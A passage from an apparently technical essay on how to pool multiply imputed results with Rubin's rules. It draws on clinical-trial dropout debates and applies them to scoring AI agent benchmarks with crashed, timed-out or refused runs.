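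Cro and colleagues call such an analysis information positive and consider it rarely if ever justifiable. The extra precision comes from an assumption that nobody can check, and the company that benefits may also have chosen that assumption. With information anchoring, a regulator and a company can argue about how the dropouts probably fared without also arguing about how much precision the analysis should gain or lose.

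The one-outcome trial provides another argument for this side. In that trial, the jump-to-reference estimate is the missing-at-random estimate multiplied by the share of drug patients who finished. If we treat that share as fixed, the true standard error shrinks by the same factor. With 40% dropout, both are 0.6 times as large as in the primary analysis. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error therefore stays the same, so a sensitivity analysis that reports the true standard error can't change whether the result is statistically significant, even if 80% of the drug group dropped out.

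Rubin's rules keep the share of information roughly constant without any special programming. Cro and colleagues proved this for repeated measurements of a continuous outcome, then checked it with simulations that resembled an asthma trial, with 250 patients per group. Rubin's variance stayed very close to the information-anchored value when up to about 40% of the drug group dropped out. The one-outcome trial behaves similarly. Its information-anchored standard errors are those in the missing-at-random column of the earlier table, and Rubin's standard errors are almost identical to them at 20% and 40% dropout but are smaller at 60%.

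They also reanalysed a trial of training for peer reviewers at the *British Medical Journal*. Reviewers who took a self-taught course scored 0.234 points higher than untrained reviewers on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard error of 0.071. But some never returned the review that the trial was meant to score, and in the self-taught group these were disproportionately people who had reviewed badly before the course. These reviewers may well have ignored the training material. Imputing their scores with copy reference, as if they had received no training, reduced the estimated benefit to 0.172. As intended, the sensitivity analysis changed the estimate but barely changed its standard error, which was 0.069.

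### The case for the repeated-sampling variance

Bartlett agrees that a sensitivity analysis should neither add nor remove information. But he defines information as one divided by the estimate's true variance across repeated trials. By that measure, jump to reference adds information, and reporting a larger variance doesn't remove it. In his view, using Rubin's variance amounts to pretending that the method is information anchored.

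He finds it equally odd that the variance shrinks as patients drop out, but he blames the assumption. Assuming that dropouts get no benefit from the drug fixes the effect on them at zero, so the more patients drop out, the more of the answer is fixed in advance. If that seems absurd, the analyst doesn't really believe the assumption and shouldn't use it, but an analyst who does believe it should apply it in the analysis as well as in the imputation.

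The 208% figure looks less strange given that it compares an estimate that uses the jump-to-reference assumption with a complete-data estimate that doesn't. If the analyst uses the assumption in both, the complete-data variance is 0.86 and the variance with 40 dropouts is 0.96, so the trial keeps 89% of its information. That is still more than the 75% in the primary analysis, so even a consistent analysis is information positive by Cro and colleagues' definition.

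The assumption also explains why the conclusion about significance doesn't change. If the drug can only help people who keep taking it, whether it works at all depends on the patients who finished, and the evidence about them is the same in both analyses. The estimated average benefit does change, and the smaller estimate would still help a regulator judge whether the benefit is large enough to matter.

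Cro and colleagues acknowledge that their variance has no long-run justification for the estimate it accompanies. They could supply one by adding random noise to the estimate until it varies as much as the interval implies, but this would make the estimate worse. In the one-outcome trial with 40% dropout, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. They don't think adding noise is usually worthwhile, and Bartlett doubts that anyone could easily explain the resulting assumptions.

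Seaman and colleagues had already suggested a compromise in their 2014 comment. If the small variance from such a strong assumption is undesirable, Rubin's overestimate of the variance may roughly offset it and better reflect the real uncertainty. But they couldn't say what the resulting variance meant in terms of repeated trials.

### Have the two sides come closer?

The argument resumed when Wolbers, Noci and colleagues, including Bartlett, offered trial statisticians a practical alternative to Rubin's rules in *Standard and reference‐based conditional mean imputation* (2022). Their method fills each gap with its expected value, then estimates the standard error by repeating the whole calculation with different patients left out. In simulations, its standard errors matched the true variation, including under reference-based assumptions.

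Cro, Morris and colleagues (2024) responded in *Comments on 'standard and reference-based conditional mean imputation'*, warning regulators that accuracy over repeated trials is desirable but not enough to justify a method, and that a variance that shrinks as more data go missing is undesirable. They explained that the variance shrinks because jump to reference forces the effect to be exactly zero for patients with missing data. Bartlett had used the same fact to argue against the assumption. Both sides therefore think jump to reference assumes too much about the dropouts, but they disagree on whether Rubin's variance is a reasonable way to compensate.

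In a 2025 paper, Nansereko and colleagues, who include both Carpenter and Bartlett, state that nobody has yet found a framework, Bayesian or otherwise, in which Rubin's variance gives correct inference for reference-based estimates. They also consider the shrinking repeated-sampling variance a problem, and propose modelling the benefit that remains after stopping as an uncertain quantity.

The paper reanalyses a trial of the antidepressant duloxetine, in which 20 of the 83 patients on the drug had incomplete data. Under jump to reference, the drug reduced depression scores by about 2.1 points more than the placebo. Rubin's interval for this difference runs from −4.35 to 0.10, which includes zero. A Bayesian analysis that applies the jump-to-reference assumption throughout gives an interval from −3.78 to −0.44, which excludes zero, so whether the result is statistically significant depends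 only on the choice of variance.

Burger's two papers from 2026 leave the dispute open. The one on bounded outcomes notes that Rubin's variance and the empirical variance measure different things. The other, *Reference-based multiple imputation for longitudinal bounded discrete outcomes* (Burger, 2026), adds that the proof of information anchoring for continuous outcomes doesn't establish it for scores on a fixed scale. It calls Rubin's intervals "a prespecified pooling convention whose coverage requires evaluation". In its 100 simulated trials, coverage for the treatment difference was 98% to 99%.

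Bartlett's position is stronger on coverage, because an interval with 99.7% coverage is not a 95% interval. But the repeated-sampling variance doesn't include doubt about the assumption either, so the narrower interval is reliable only to the extent that jump to reference is. The best argument for Rubin's variance is that it leaves some room for that doubt. In the one-outcome trial, the extra $4\pi\sigma^2/n$ is equivalent to being unsure of the dropouts' true average by a standard deviation of $2\sigma/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dropouts. That is 3.2 points of pain with 40 dropouts but only 0.3 with 4,000, even though we learn no more from a larger trial about how people fare after they stop the drug if nobody measures them.

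The allowance can be too large or too small. In the duloxetine trial, Nansereko and colleagues couldn't reproduce Rubin's standard error with any degree of doubt they considered plausible. In the trial of peer reviewers, Cro and colleagues also tried an analysis based on a survey that asked editors and other staff at the journal how they thought the missing reviews would compare with the others. The respondents' uncertainty raised the standard error to 0.132, nearly double the 0.069 from copy reference and Rubin's rules.

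## What do Rubin's rules give for failed agent runs?

The theory from clinical trials is well developed, but a search of research papers and the web in late 2026 found no published evaluation of AI agents that fills in failed runs several times and combines the results with Rubin's rules. The calculation below is therefore original. It adapts the one-outcome trial from Bartlett's proof by replacing average pain with success rates.

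### The nearest published work

Some evaluators who treat failed runs as missing data report bounds instead of imputing. *Fig* (2026) measures how often language models attempt six kinds of behaviour in multi-agent games, and treats errors, refusals and unfinished episodes as missing. It sets the missing results to whichever values, zero or one, most help the intervention being tested, and then to whichever most hurt it. With these bounds, the intervention raised the attempt rate by between 1.5 and 16.4 percentage points. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) lost one of 720 runs on SWE-bench tasks, and counting that run as a success instead of a failure changed the estimated effect by 0.4 points. Bounds need no assumption about the failed runs, but they are informative only when few runs fail. In the 500-task example, they range from 48% to 68%.

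Others fill each gap with a single value. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) has a table of 1.1 million results from 18 language models, with 4.3% of the entries missing. The researchers filled most of these gaps with predictions from a neural network trained on the observed scores. This resembles using a reference model, because the network learns how hard each question is from the models that answered it. But with only one value per gap, there is no variance between imputations to report. Benchmarks of statistical methods also fill each gap once. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) found no agreed rule for methods that fail on some datasets and compared four ways of filling the gaps. One enters the worst possible value if a method fails more than 20% of the time.

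The closest use of Rubin's rules is in survey research, where language models do the imputing. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, took samples of 500 people who had answered every relevant question and hid half of the answers to one opinion question. Language models then filled in the hidden answers, in most cases after seeing the complete answers of similar respondents. The researchers made five completed datasets, used each to estimate how strongly the opinion was related to political ideology, and pooled the estimates with Rubin's rules. Because they had the real answers, they could check how often the 95% intervals contained the right value:

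| Who or what filled the gaps | Completely at random | At random | Not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard statistical method | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b, shown 100 respondents | 91% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, shown 100 respondents | 84% | 78% | 85% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, shown none | 64% | 60% | 68% |

Of the methods in the study, only the standard statistical one included the first step of the procedure, which is to draw plausible values for the parameters of the imputation model. The language-model methods left it out. This normally makes intervals too narrow, but the main problem here seems to be bias. When Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the exercise 100 times for two of the questions with a Qwen model, the intervals were wide enough for the variation in the estimates but missed the right value because the estimates were biased. The bias depended on the topic, and coverage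 was lowest in surveys about race and about gender and leadership.

Repeated answers from a language model can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), Stef van Buuren asked GPT-4o mini 400 questions ten times each, with and without the passage that contained the answer. On 41 questions, the model was right with the passage but kept giving the same wrong answer without it. One question was what "AFC" stands for. The passage was about American football, but without it the model almost always answered with the name of the Asian football federation. If these repeated answers were used as imputations, the variance between them would be close to zero. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), which also pools language models' answers with Rubin's rules, includes a check that this variance is positive. The check would catch a model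 that never varies its answers but would miss one whose answers vary around the wrong value.

An evaluator could similarly ask a language model to predict whether each failed run would have passed. The survey results suggest that bias would be the main danger. Imputation from a reference model instead uses the measured success rate of a second model, but it assumes that this rate applies to the target model's failed runs.

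### The score and its variance

Let $p_a$ be the success rate of the target model's finished runs and $p_r$ the success rate of the reference model, with a gap of $d = p_a - p_r$. The outcome of a run that succeeds with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the two variances are $s_a = p_a(1-p_a)$ and $s_r = p_r(1-p_r)$. Let $q$ be the share of the target model's runs that fail, $n$ the number of target runs (including the failed ones), and $n_R$ the number of reference runs. For now, we assume that all runs are independent and that the two models have different tasks from the same pool.

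In each round of imputation, the evaluator draws a plausible success rate for the reference model, uses it to draw an outcome for every failed run, and calculates the score on the completed table. Over many rounds the random draws average out, and the pooled score is

$$\bar\theta = (1-q)\,p_a + q\,p_r.$$

Here and in the formulas below, the evaluator uses the observed rates. In the 500-task example, this gives $0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 58\%$.

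To find the repeated-sampling variance, think of the score as an average over the 500 target runs. A finished run adds a one or a zero, and a failed run adds $p_r$. The finished outcomes vary by chance, which accounts for $(1-q)s_a$. The number of runs that finish also varies, and this matters because a finished run adds $p_a$ on average instead of $p_r$, which accounts for $q(1-q)d^2$. Finally, $p_r$ is itself an estimate from $n_R$ runs. Together,

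$$V = \frac{(1-q)\,s_a + q(1-q)\,d^2}{n} + \frac{q^2 s_r}{n_R}.$$

Rubin's rules start from the ordinary variance of a completed table, which also includes the variation in the imputed outcomes. To this they add the variance between completed tables:

$$W = \frac{(1-q)\,s_a + q\,s_r + q(1-q)\,d^2}{n}, \qquad B = \frac{q\,s_r}{n} + \frac{q^2 s_r}{n_R}.$$

Subtracting $V$ from their sum leaves the excess in Rubin's variance:

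$$T - V = \frac{2q\,s_r}{n}.$$

With the numbers from the example, $V$ is 0.000407 and $T$ is 0.000607, so Rubin's variance is about 49% too large:

| Calculation | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, repeated-sampling variance | 58% | 2.02 points | 54.0–62.0% |
| Imputation, Rubin's variance | 58% | 2.46 points | 53.2–62.8% |
| The 400 finished runs alone | 60% | 2.45 points | 55.2–64.8% |
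| If all 500 runs had finished, at 60% | 60% | 2.19 points | 55.7–64.3% |

If the assumption about the failed runs is true, Rubin's interval has about 98% coverage with a very large number of imputations. Using 50 imputations would give nearly the same result, with a standard error of 2.47 points.

The excess is modest compared with that in the trials where half the patients stopped treatment, partly because only a fifth of the runs failed. Another reason is that the reference model affects the score only through the imputed outcomes, whereas a trial's control group is also the comparison group.

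### Why the score seems more precise than complete data

The true standard error is 2.02 points with 100 of the 500 results missing and 2.19 points when all 500 runs finish, so losing results appears to make the score more precise.

Suppose the 100 failed runs had finished and, as assumed, succeeded half the time. The number of successes would have varied by about 5 from one study to the next, which is 1 point on the score. Imputation replaces that random number with the expected number, 50. The expected number is also uncertain because it comes from the reference model's results, but it varies by only 2.2 successes, or 0.45 points on the score, because it is based on 500 reference runs instead of the 100 failed ones.

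This gain depends on having more reference runs than failed runs. With 100 reference runs, the imputed score would be as precise as a score from the complete data, with a standard error of 2.21 points, and with fewer it would be less precise.

Rubin's rules give a larger variance because they count the variation in those 100 outcomes twice, once within the completed tables and once between them, although the pooled score doesn't contain it. The double counting is right when the imputations come from the target model's own finished runs, because a lucky set of finished runs also makes the imputed outcomes too high, and the extra variance allows for this. When the imputations come from an independent reference model, the target model's luck doesn't affect the imputed outcomes, so the extra variance isn't needed.

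Even the ordinary standard error formula overstates the uncertainty here. Treating the pooled score of 58% as 290 successes in 500 real runs gives a standard error of 2.21 points, compared with the true 2.02. Adding the variance between imputations makes the overestimate larger.

The two standard errors drift apart as more runs fail. The next table keeps 500 runs for each model and the same two success rates:

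| Failed share | Imputed score | True standard error | Rubin's standard error | Finished runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 2.19 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| 20% | 58% | 2.02 | 2.46 | 2.45 |
| 40% | 56% | 1.93 | 2.78 | 2.83 |
| 60% | 54% | 1.94 | 3.13 | 3.46 |
| 80% | 52% | 2.05 | 3.49 | 4.90 |
| 100% | 50% | 2.24 | 3.87 | – |

In the last row, the target model finished none of its runs. It still receives a score of 50%, with a true standard error of 2.24 points, because the score is the reference model's. As in the trials, this precision comes from the assumption, which few readers would accept for a model that refused every task.

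Rubin's standard error is more sensible because it grows as more results go missing. With up to about 40% of runs failed, it stays close to the standard error from the finished runs alone, which is roughly what information anchoring requires. But Rubin's rules would still give the model that never finished a run an interval from about 42% to 58%, even though the evaluator has no evidence about that model.

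### The difference between the two models

Evaluators often want to know how far the target model is ahead of the reference model. After imputation, the estimated difference is $(1-q)(p_a-p_r)$, because the imputed part of the target model's score matches the reference model. The excess in Rubin's variance is then

$$2q\,s_r\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n_R}\right).$$

With equal numbers of runs this becomes $4q\,s_r/n$, the same form as in the one-outcome trial. Bartlett also cites 2017 simulations by Gao and colleagues with repeated yes-or-no outcomes, the closest medical equivalent to success rates. Rubin's variance was too large in those simulations as well.

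In the 500-task example, the estimated difference is 8 points. Its true standard error is 2.66 points, which gives a 95% interval of 2.8 to 13.2 points. Rubin's rules give a standard error of 3.33 points and a wider interval of 1.5 to 14.5 points. The finished runs alone give a difference of 10 points with a standard error of 3.32 points.

As in the one-outcome trial, imputation with the true variance shrinks the difference and its standard error by the same proportion, so the estimate stays about 3.0 standard errors above zero. With Rubin's variance, it is only 2.4 standard errors above zero. The target model would still count as significantly better here, but a smaller difference could lose significance.

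### What if the failed runs would have gone differently?

All the coverage figures so far are for a target model that would have succeeded on half of its failed runs. Suppose it would have succeeded on only a quarter of them, 25 points below the reference model's rate. Its true score is then $0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 25\% = 53\%$, but the evaluator still reports 58%. The data are the same, so both standard errors are the same, but the intervals are centred 5 points too high.

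| Success rate the failed runs would have had | True score | Coverage, Rubin's variance | Coverage, repeated-sampling variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as assumed | 58% | 98% | 95% |
| 40% | 56% | 92% | 83% |
| 25% | 53% | 47% | 30% |
| 11.8% | 50.4% | 8% | 3% |
| 0% | 48% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The 11.8% is the pass rate that Buchanan and colleagues found for timed-out runs on Terminal-Bench.

A weaker reference model can also make the target model look worse than it is. If the runs failed because of a rate limit, they would probably have succeeded as often as the finished ones, 60% of the time. The true score would then be 60%, and coverage would be 92% and 83%, as in the 40% row. Dropping the failed runs would give the right answer in this case.

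But dropping the failed runs is worse than imputing them if they would have gone badly. In the 25% row, the 400 finished runs give a score of 60% when the true score is 53%, and their interval would contain the true score only about 18% of the time. Imputing from a weaker model at least moves the score in the right direction.

The extra width of Rubin's interval therefore gives only limited protection. Coverage stays at 95% or more as long as the failed runs' true success rate is within about 7 points of the reference model's. As in the trials, that margin depends on the amount of data, not on what is known about the missing outcomes. With ten times as many tasks and reference runs, and the same share of failures, the margin is only 2.4 points. With that much data, both intervals would almost never contain the true score if the failed runs would have succeeded 25 points less often than the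 reference model.

Increasing only the reference model's runs tenfold would reduce the true standard error from 2.02 to 1.97 points and would not change the 5-point error.

### When both models run the same tasks

Most benchmarks give every model the same tasks, so two models' results tend to rise and fall together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends comparing models task by task. This reduces the variance of the estimated difference by twice the covariance between their results, compared with treating the results as independent.

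*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. For models with similar scores, the variance of the difference between their results on a task was usually about $p(1-p)$, the variance of one model's result. Independent results would give about twice that variance, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the two models' results. In the 500-task example, with no failed runs, that correlation would reduce the standard error of the difference from 3.1 points to 2.2.

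When the two models share tasks, the evaluator can impute a failed run's outcome either by drawing it from the reference model's overall success rate, as before, or by copying the reference model's result on the same task. With copying, if the reference model solved task 37, the target model's failed run on task 37 counts as a success.

Assume a correlation of 0.5 and failures that have nothing to do with the task. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

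| Tasks and method | Quantity | True standard error | Rubin's standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks, overall rate | Score | 2.02 | 2.46 | 98% |
| Same tasks, overall rate | Score | 2.20 | 2.46 | 97% |
| Same tasks, copied result | Score | 2.21 | 2.21 | 95% |
| Different tasks, overall rate | Difference | 2.66 | 3.33 | 99% |
| Same tasks, overall rate | Difference | 1.98 | 2.67 | 99% |
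| Same tasks, copied result | Difference | 1.99 | 1.99 | 95% |

Running both models on the same tasks brings Rubin's variance for the score closer to the true variance. If the benchmark happens to contain easy tasks, both the target model's finished runs and the reference runs that supply the imputations go well. The same luck therefore partly affects the score twice, which Rubin's rules allow for. If $c$ is the covariance between the two models' results on a task, the excess of Rubin's variance over the true variance falls by $2q(1-q)c/n$, from 0.00020 to 0.00012 in this example.

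For the difference between the models, however, the analyst's formula gives too large a standard error. Comparing the models task by task makes the true standard error much smaller, but the imputed outcomes are drawn at random without regard to task. This weakens the apparent correlation between the two models' results, so the formula misses part of the precision gained from using the same tasks. An analyst who also ignored the pairing would get a standard error of 3.33 points, two-thirds more than the true 1.98.

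If the evaluator fills in failed runs by copying the reference model's results, nothing is drawn at random, so every completed table is the same. The variance between tables is then zero, and Rubin's rules reduce to the ordinary variance formula. That formula gives the correct variance for the score, because each task has one real result from one of the two models. The calculation is the same as for a deployed system that falls back on the reference model, but the score has a different meaning if the evaluator presents it as the target model's own.

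Copying also requires a weaker assumption than using the overall rate. The evaluator has to assume only that the target model would have matched the reference model on the tasks whose runs failed, even if those tasks were unusually hard. Copying is less precise, because the imputed part of the score comes from 100 reference runs instead of 500, but the loss is only about 0.2 points when the tasks are different and almost nothing when they are shared.

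The weakness of copying is that it counts every failed task as an exact tie between the two models, so many failures make the models look both similar and precisely measured. If 400 of the 500 runs failed at random, the estimated difference would shrink from 10 points to 2, with a standard error of only 1 point, even though both models had results on only 100 tasks. The ordinary formula would give the correct variance for this estimate, but the ties are an assumption that a reader could easily mistake for evidence.

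### Clustered tasks and repeated runs

The formulas above also treat each task as independent evidence. Many benchmarks have groups of related tasks, such as several bugs from one software project, and a model that works well on that project may solve most of them. Miller describes a standard error that allows for such clusters. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times as large as the ordinary standard error for Anthropic's models, but on RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated three strengths of clustering and found that the clustered standard error was on average about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the ordinary one.

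An error of that size can easily outweigh the excess in Rubin's variance. $W$ is too small if the analyst ignores the clusters, and $B$ is too small if the imputer ignores them when estimating the reference rate. The interval can then be too narrow, even though imputation from a reference model would by itself make it too wide.

Repeated runs of the same task are an extreme kind of cluster. Suppose that the 500 runs of the target model are really 100 tasks with five runs each, and that one run of each task crashes. The reference model has five runs on each of 100 other tasks. The success rates are still 60% and 50%, and differences in difficulty between tasks account for half of the variation in each model's results. The imputed score is again 58%, but its true standard error is now 3.2 points:

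| How the evaluator treats the runs | Rubin's standard error | True standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As 500 independent runs | 2.46 | 3.19 | 87% |
| As 100 tasks with five runs each | 3.49 | 3.19 | 97% |

In the second row, the analyst calculates the standard error from the 100 task averages, and the imputer allows for the repeated tasks when drawing the reference rate. The excess in Rubin's variance is still $2q\,s_r/n$, or 0.0002, but it matters less because the variance it adds to is more than twice as large as before.

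Repeated runs are still useful, because a single run per task is a noisy measurement. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two kinds of agent software. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. A new set of tasks would add more variation, since these runs all used the same tasks. Miller considers a case in which the chance of success on each task is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Running every task a second time removes a third of the variance, but further runs can bring the total reduction to at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

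Repeated runs can also make the reference model unnecessary for some failures. When one of five runs crashes, the target model's other four runs on that task are better evidence than the reference model's runs. But if the target model refuses a task all five times, the evaluator has no target-model results on that task to draw from.

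## Would failed runs have gone as the reference model's runs did?

An evaluator can sometimes find out how a failed run would have gone by removing whatever stopped it. More memory prevents some crashes, and a longer time limit prevents most timeouts. For a few models, the developer has published results with the safeguards off. Such experiments test the assumption used in the 500-task example, that the target model's failed runs would have gone as the reference model's runs did. The evaluator can apply this assumption by using the reference model's overall success rate or by copying its result on the same task, and one method can be wrong where the other is right.

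### Crashes

The best evidence on crashes comes from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026). When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own machines, as many as 6% of tasks failed because the isolated computer running them broke down. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task, and Anthropic's system treated it as a hard limit, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The provider used for the official leaderboard allowed such spikes.

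Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, in the same harness, under six resource settings, from strict limits to none at all:

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| From the strict limit to three times as much | 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| From three times as much to no limit | Down another 1.6 points | Up almost 4 points |
| Whole range | 5.8% to 0.5% | Up 6 points (p < 0.01) |

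In the first step, 3.7% of runs stopped crashing, but the score barely changed. Anthropic concludes that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. The p-value supports this only weakly, because it means that chance alone would produce a change this large 40% of the time. If half of the rescued runs had succeeded, the score would have risen by only 1.9 points, and the scores in this range differed by nearly that much. The runs themselves are better evidence, because Anthropic found that the agents typically explored, hit the memory limit and stopped without ever being on the way to a correct solution.

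The repairs to Terminal-Bench support the same conclusion. For two tasks, gpt2-codegolf and torch-pipeline-parallelism, the maintainers raised the memory limit and changed nothing else. Buchanan and colleagues found that success rates across all agents rose from 15.0% to 18.3% on the first and from 8.3% to 10.0% on the second. Both tasks were hard as well as memory-intensive, and most agents still failed them with enough memory.

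Anthropic also describes most of its infrastructure errors as unrelated to the model's ability to solve the tasks. Even so, the results may not be missing completely at random, because crashes with a purely technical cause can still occur mostly in runs that were unlikely to succeed. Agents that use too much memory tend to be working on hard tasks or trying poor methods.

In the second step in the table, however, errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the rescued runs would explain less than half of the rise in the score even if all of them had succeeded. The rest came from runs that hadn't crashed before. With more memory, agents could install large software packages or run heavy tests, and some of these methods worked. In a smaller experiment on SWE-bench, with 227 problems and ten runs each, the score rose by 1.54 points when the agents had five times as much memory. Unlimited memory makes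 the benchmark easier, so rerunning crashed tasks with it doesn't show how they would have gone under the original conditions.

Copying the reference model's result on the same task can also be wrong. One Terminal-Bench task, bn-fit-modify, asks the agent to fit a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages, which uses up the memory before they start on the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. If the target model installs the packages and the reference model writes the mathematics from scratch, copying gives the target model credit for a method it didn't use.

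For crashes caused by memory limits, the reference model's success rate is probably too high, unless the reference model is very weak. For crashes caused by a provider's outage or rate limit, the target model's own success rate on similar tasks is the better guess, so the reference model's rate is too low if it is weaker than the target model and too high if it is stronger. The evaluator should still compare runs of similar length, because an outage at a random moment is more likely to interrupt a six-hour run than a ten-minute one, and long tasks are often hard.

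### Timeouts

A timeout needs imputation only if the score should show what the agent could do with more time. Experiments with longer limits show that some timed-out runs were close to success and others were nowhere near it.

Many of the timeouts in Buchanan and colleagues' tests were recoverable. With GPT-5.4 mini under the normal time limits, OpenAI's Codex harness scored about 30 points higher than Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. When runs had up to 32 times as long, the gap was 5 points. Assuming Codex's score didn't fall, roughly a quarter of all Terminus-2 runs must have gone from unsuccessful timeouts to successes, because extra time can't help a run that has already finished. Terminus-2 itself contributed to the timeouts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that it had 2.7 times as many timeouts as another harness, mini-SWE-agent,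 because of the way it waits for commands to finish. A run that times out for this reason may be no worse than one that finishes.

An earlier Anthropic result looks just as encouraging but is harder to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under the standard limits, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an online summary of results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports 92.1% with a four-hour limit, about four times the usual one. But Anthropic also used the repaired tasks from version 2.1 for that test. Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents on the two versions, and their fitted line predicts that an agent with 82% on the old version would score about 87% on the repaired one without any general increase in time. So perhaps half of the ten-point gain came from the longer limit.

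Other timed-out runs had much further to go. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives agents 90 minutes for each of 46 long tasks and awards partial credit from 0 to 1, counting a task as solved at 0.95. Of the 660 unsolved runs, 518 ended at the time limit while the agent was still working. Their average credit ranged from 0.10 to 0.35 across models. Nobody knows whether the agents would have kept up the same pace, but if they had, a run with 0.35 would have needed about four hours in total to reach 0.95, and a run with 0.10 about fourteen.

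Weaker models also get less out of extra time. In Buchanan and colleagues' longer tests, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models solved more tasks as the limit rose, but they levelled off below the stronger models. By then timeouts had almost disappeared for most agents, so the tasks they still failed were ones they couldn't solve, and many of the original timeouts would have become wrong answers. An agent with enough time to finish may also still do the task badly. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) had coding agents write software tests. A limit of 600 seconds greatly increased the share of tests that would run, but gaps remained in how faithfully the tests did what they were meant to do.

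How often a model times out can depend as much on how long it tends to keep working as on its ability. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested two models on coding tasks. The time limit ended 12.6% of the larger model's runs but only 0.3% of the smaller one's. The smaller model had many unsuccessful runs, but 97% of those on the main test machine ended because it declared the work finished. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the limit is eight hours, Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time. Its leaderboard entry used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, according to Terminal-Bench. A reference model that stops early has few missing outcomes of its own, but its results are weak evidence of how a slower, more persistent model's runs would have ended.

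The reference rate also depends on the time limit. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write new training tasks of a suitable difficulty, starting from 24 existing tasks in three groups. The researchers ran Kimi K3 with 45 minutes per task and again with 180. The group with the lowest score at 45 minutes, 0.06, gained the most, and the group that had scored highest lost its lead. The extra time mattered because the agent had to test its draft on another model to learn how hard it was, and then adjust it. An evaluator who wants to know how the target model would do with three hours therefore can't use reference results from a 45-minute limit, even if the two models are equally good.

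Sometimes a run fails because the grading tests time out, not the agent. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists five tasks in an older version of Terminal-Bench where this happened to both of the agents it compared. The tests still didn't finish when the researchers raised the limits to an hour for Codex's solutions. Imputing these five at the reference model's overall success rate would count some of them as successes, though neither agent could get a passing grade on them. Copying the reference model's results on these tasks would at least treat both agents alike.

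Evaluators generally can't tell whether the reference model's success rate is too high or too low for timed-out runs until they rerun some of them with a longer limit. The rate is more likely to be too high if the original limit was long, because the runs that timed out were mostly stuck or far from done. If the limit was short and the harness slow, the timed-out runs may have been nearly as likely to succeed as the rest, and a weak reference model's rate could be too low.

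### Refusals are concentrated in certain tasks

Giving a model more memory or time doesn't stop it from refusing a task, so the first evidence to check is which tasks it refuses. LatchBio, the company behind SpatialBench, made 10,552 runs with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The model almost always refused tasks about how viruses evade immunity or how bacteria resist drugs, and it often refused to interpret human genomes. It never refused tasks about zebrafish or mice. It answered seven tasks in one set of 100 on drug development.

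LatchBio found it hard to say how much better Fable 5.1 was than Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 answered too few tasks and those tasks differed in difficulty. The reference model's overall rate has the same weakness, because it is measured on the whole benchmark rather than on the topics that the safeguards block.

Refusals also varied with the harness. On a verified version of SpatialBench, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi but only 16.8% in Claude Code, so at least 32% of the runs were on tasks the model would sometimes do in one harness and refuse in the other. An evaluator could fill some of the gaps with the target model's own results from the other harness, although the harness may also affect the success rate.

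Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) makes it possible to compare success rates on refused and other tasks. The company ran Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as fallbacks and, as with Fable 5, also published scores that count every fallback-assisted task as a failure. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score falls from 85.02% to 79.03% of 267 runs, or from 227 successes to 211. The fallbacks helped with 23 runs, so 16 of those succeeded. The same subtraction works for SRE Bench, where they helped with 195 of 262 tasks and the score falls from 22.90% to 10.69%:

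| Benchmark | Success without a fallback | Success with a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 211 of 244 (86%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| SRE Bench | 28 of 67 (42%) | 32 of 195 (16%) |

The difference on Terminal-Bench could be chance, since it is based on 23 runs. The difference on SRE Bench is about 25 points, nearly four times its standard error. Part of it may be due to a different model doing the work. But Opus 5 is not much weaker than Fable 5.1 on some of Vals AI's other tests, such as a set of AI research tasks (32.1% against 35.0%). The more likely explanation is that the refused tasks are harder than the rest.

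These counts still don't show what Fable 5.1 would have scored on the refused tasks. It might have solved 16% of them, as the fallbacks did, or 42%, as it did on the tasks it was allowed to finish, or more. Without interruptions, its score on SRE Bench could be anywhere from 11% to 85% (28 to 223 successes out of 262).

### The same model without the classifiers

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to a small group of approved partners, makes a rare direct test possible. It is Fable 5 without the relevant safeguards, so its results on a blocked task are close to those Fable 5 would have produced without the block. The natural reference model is Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback.

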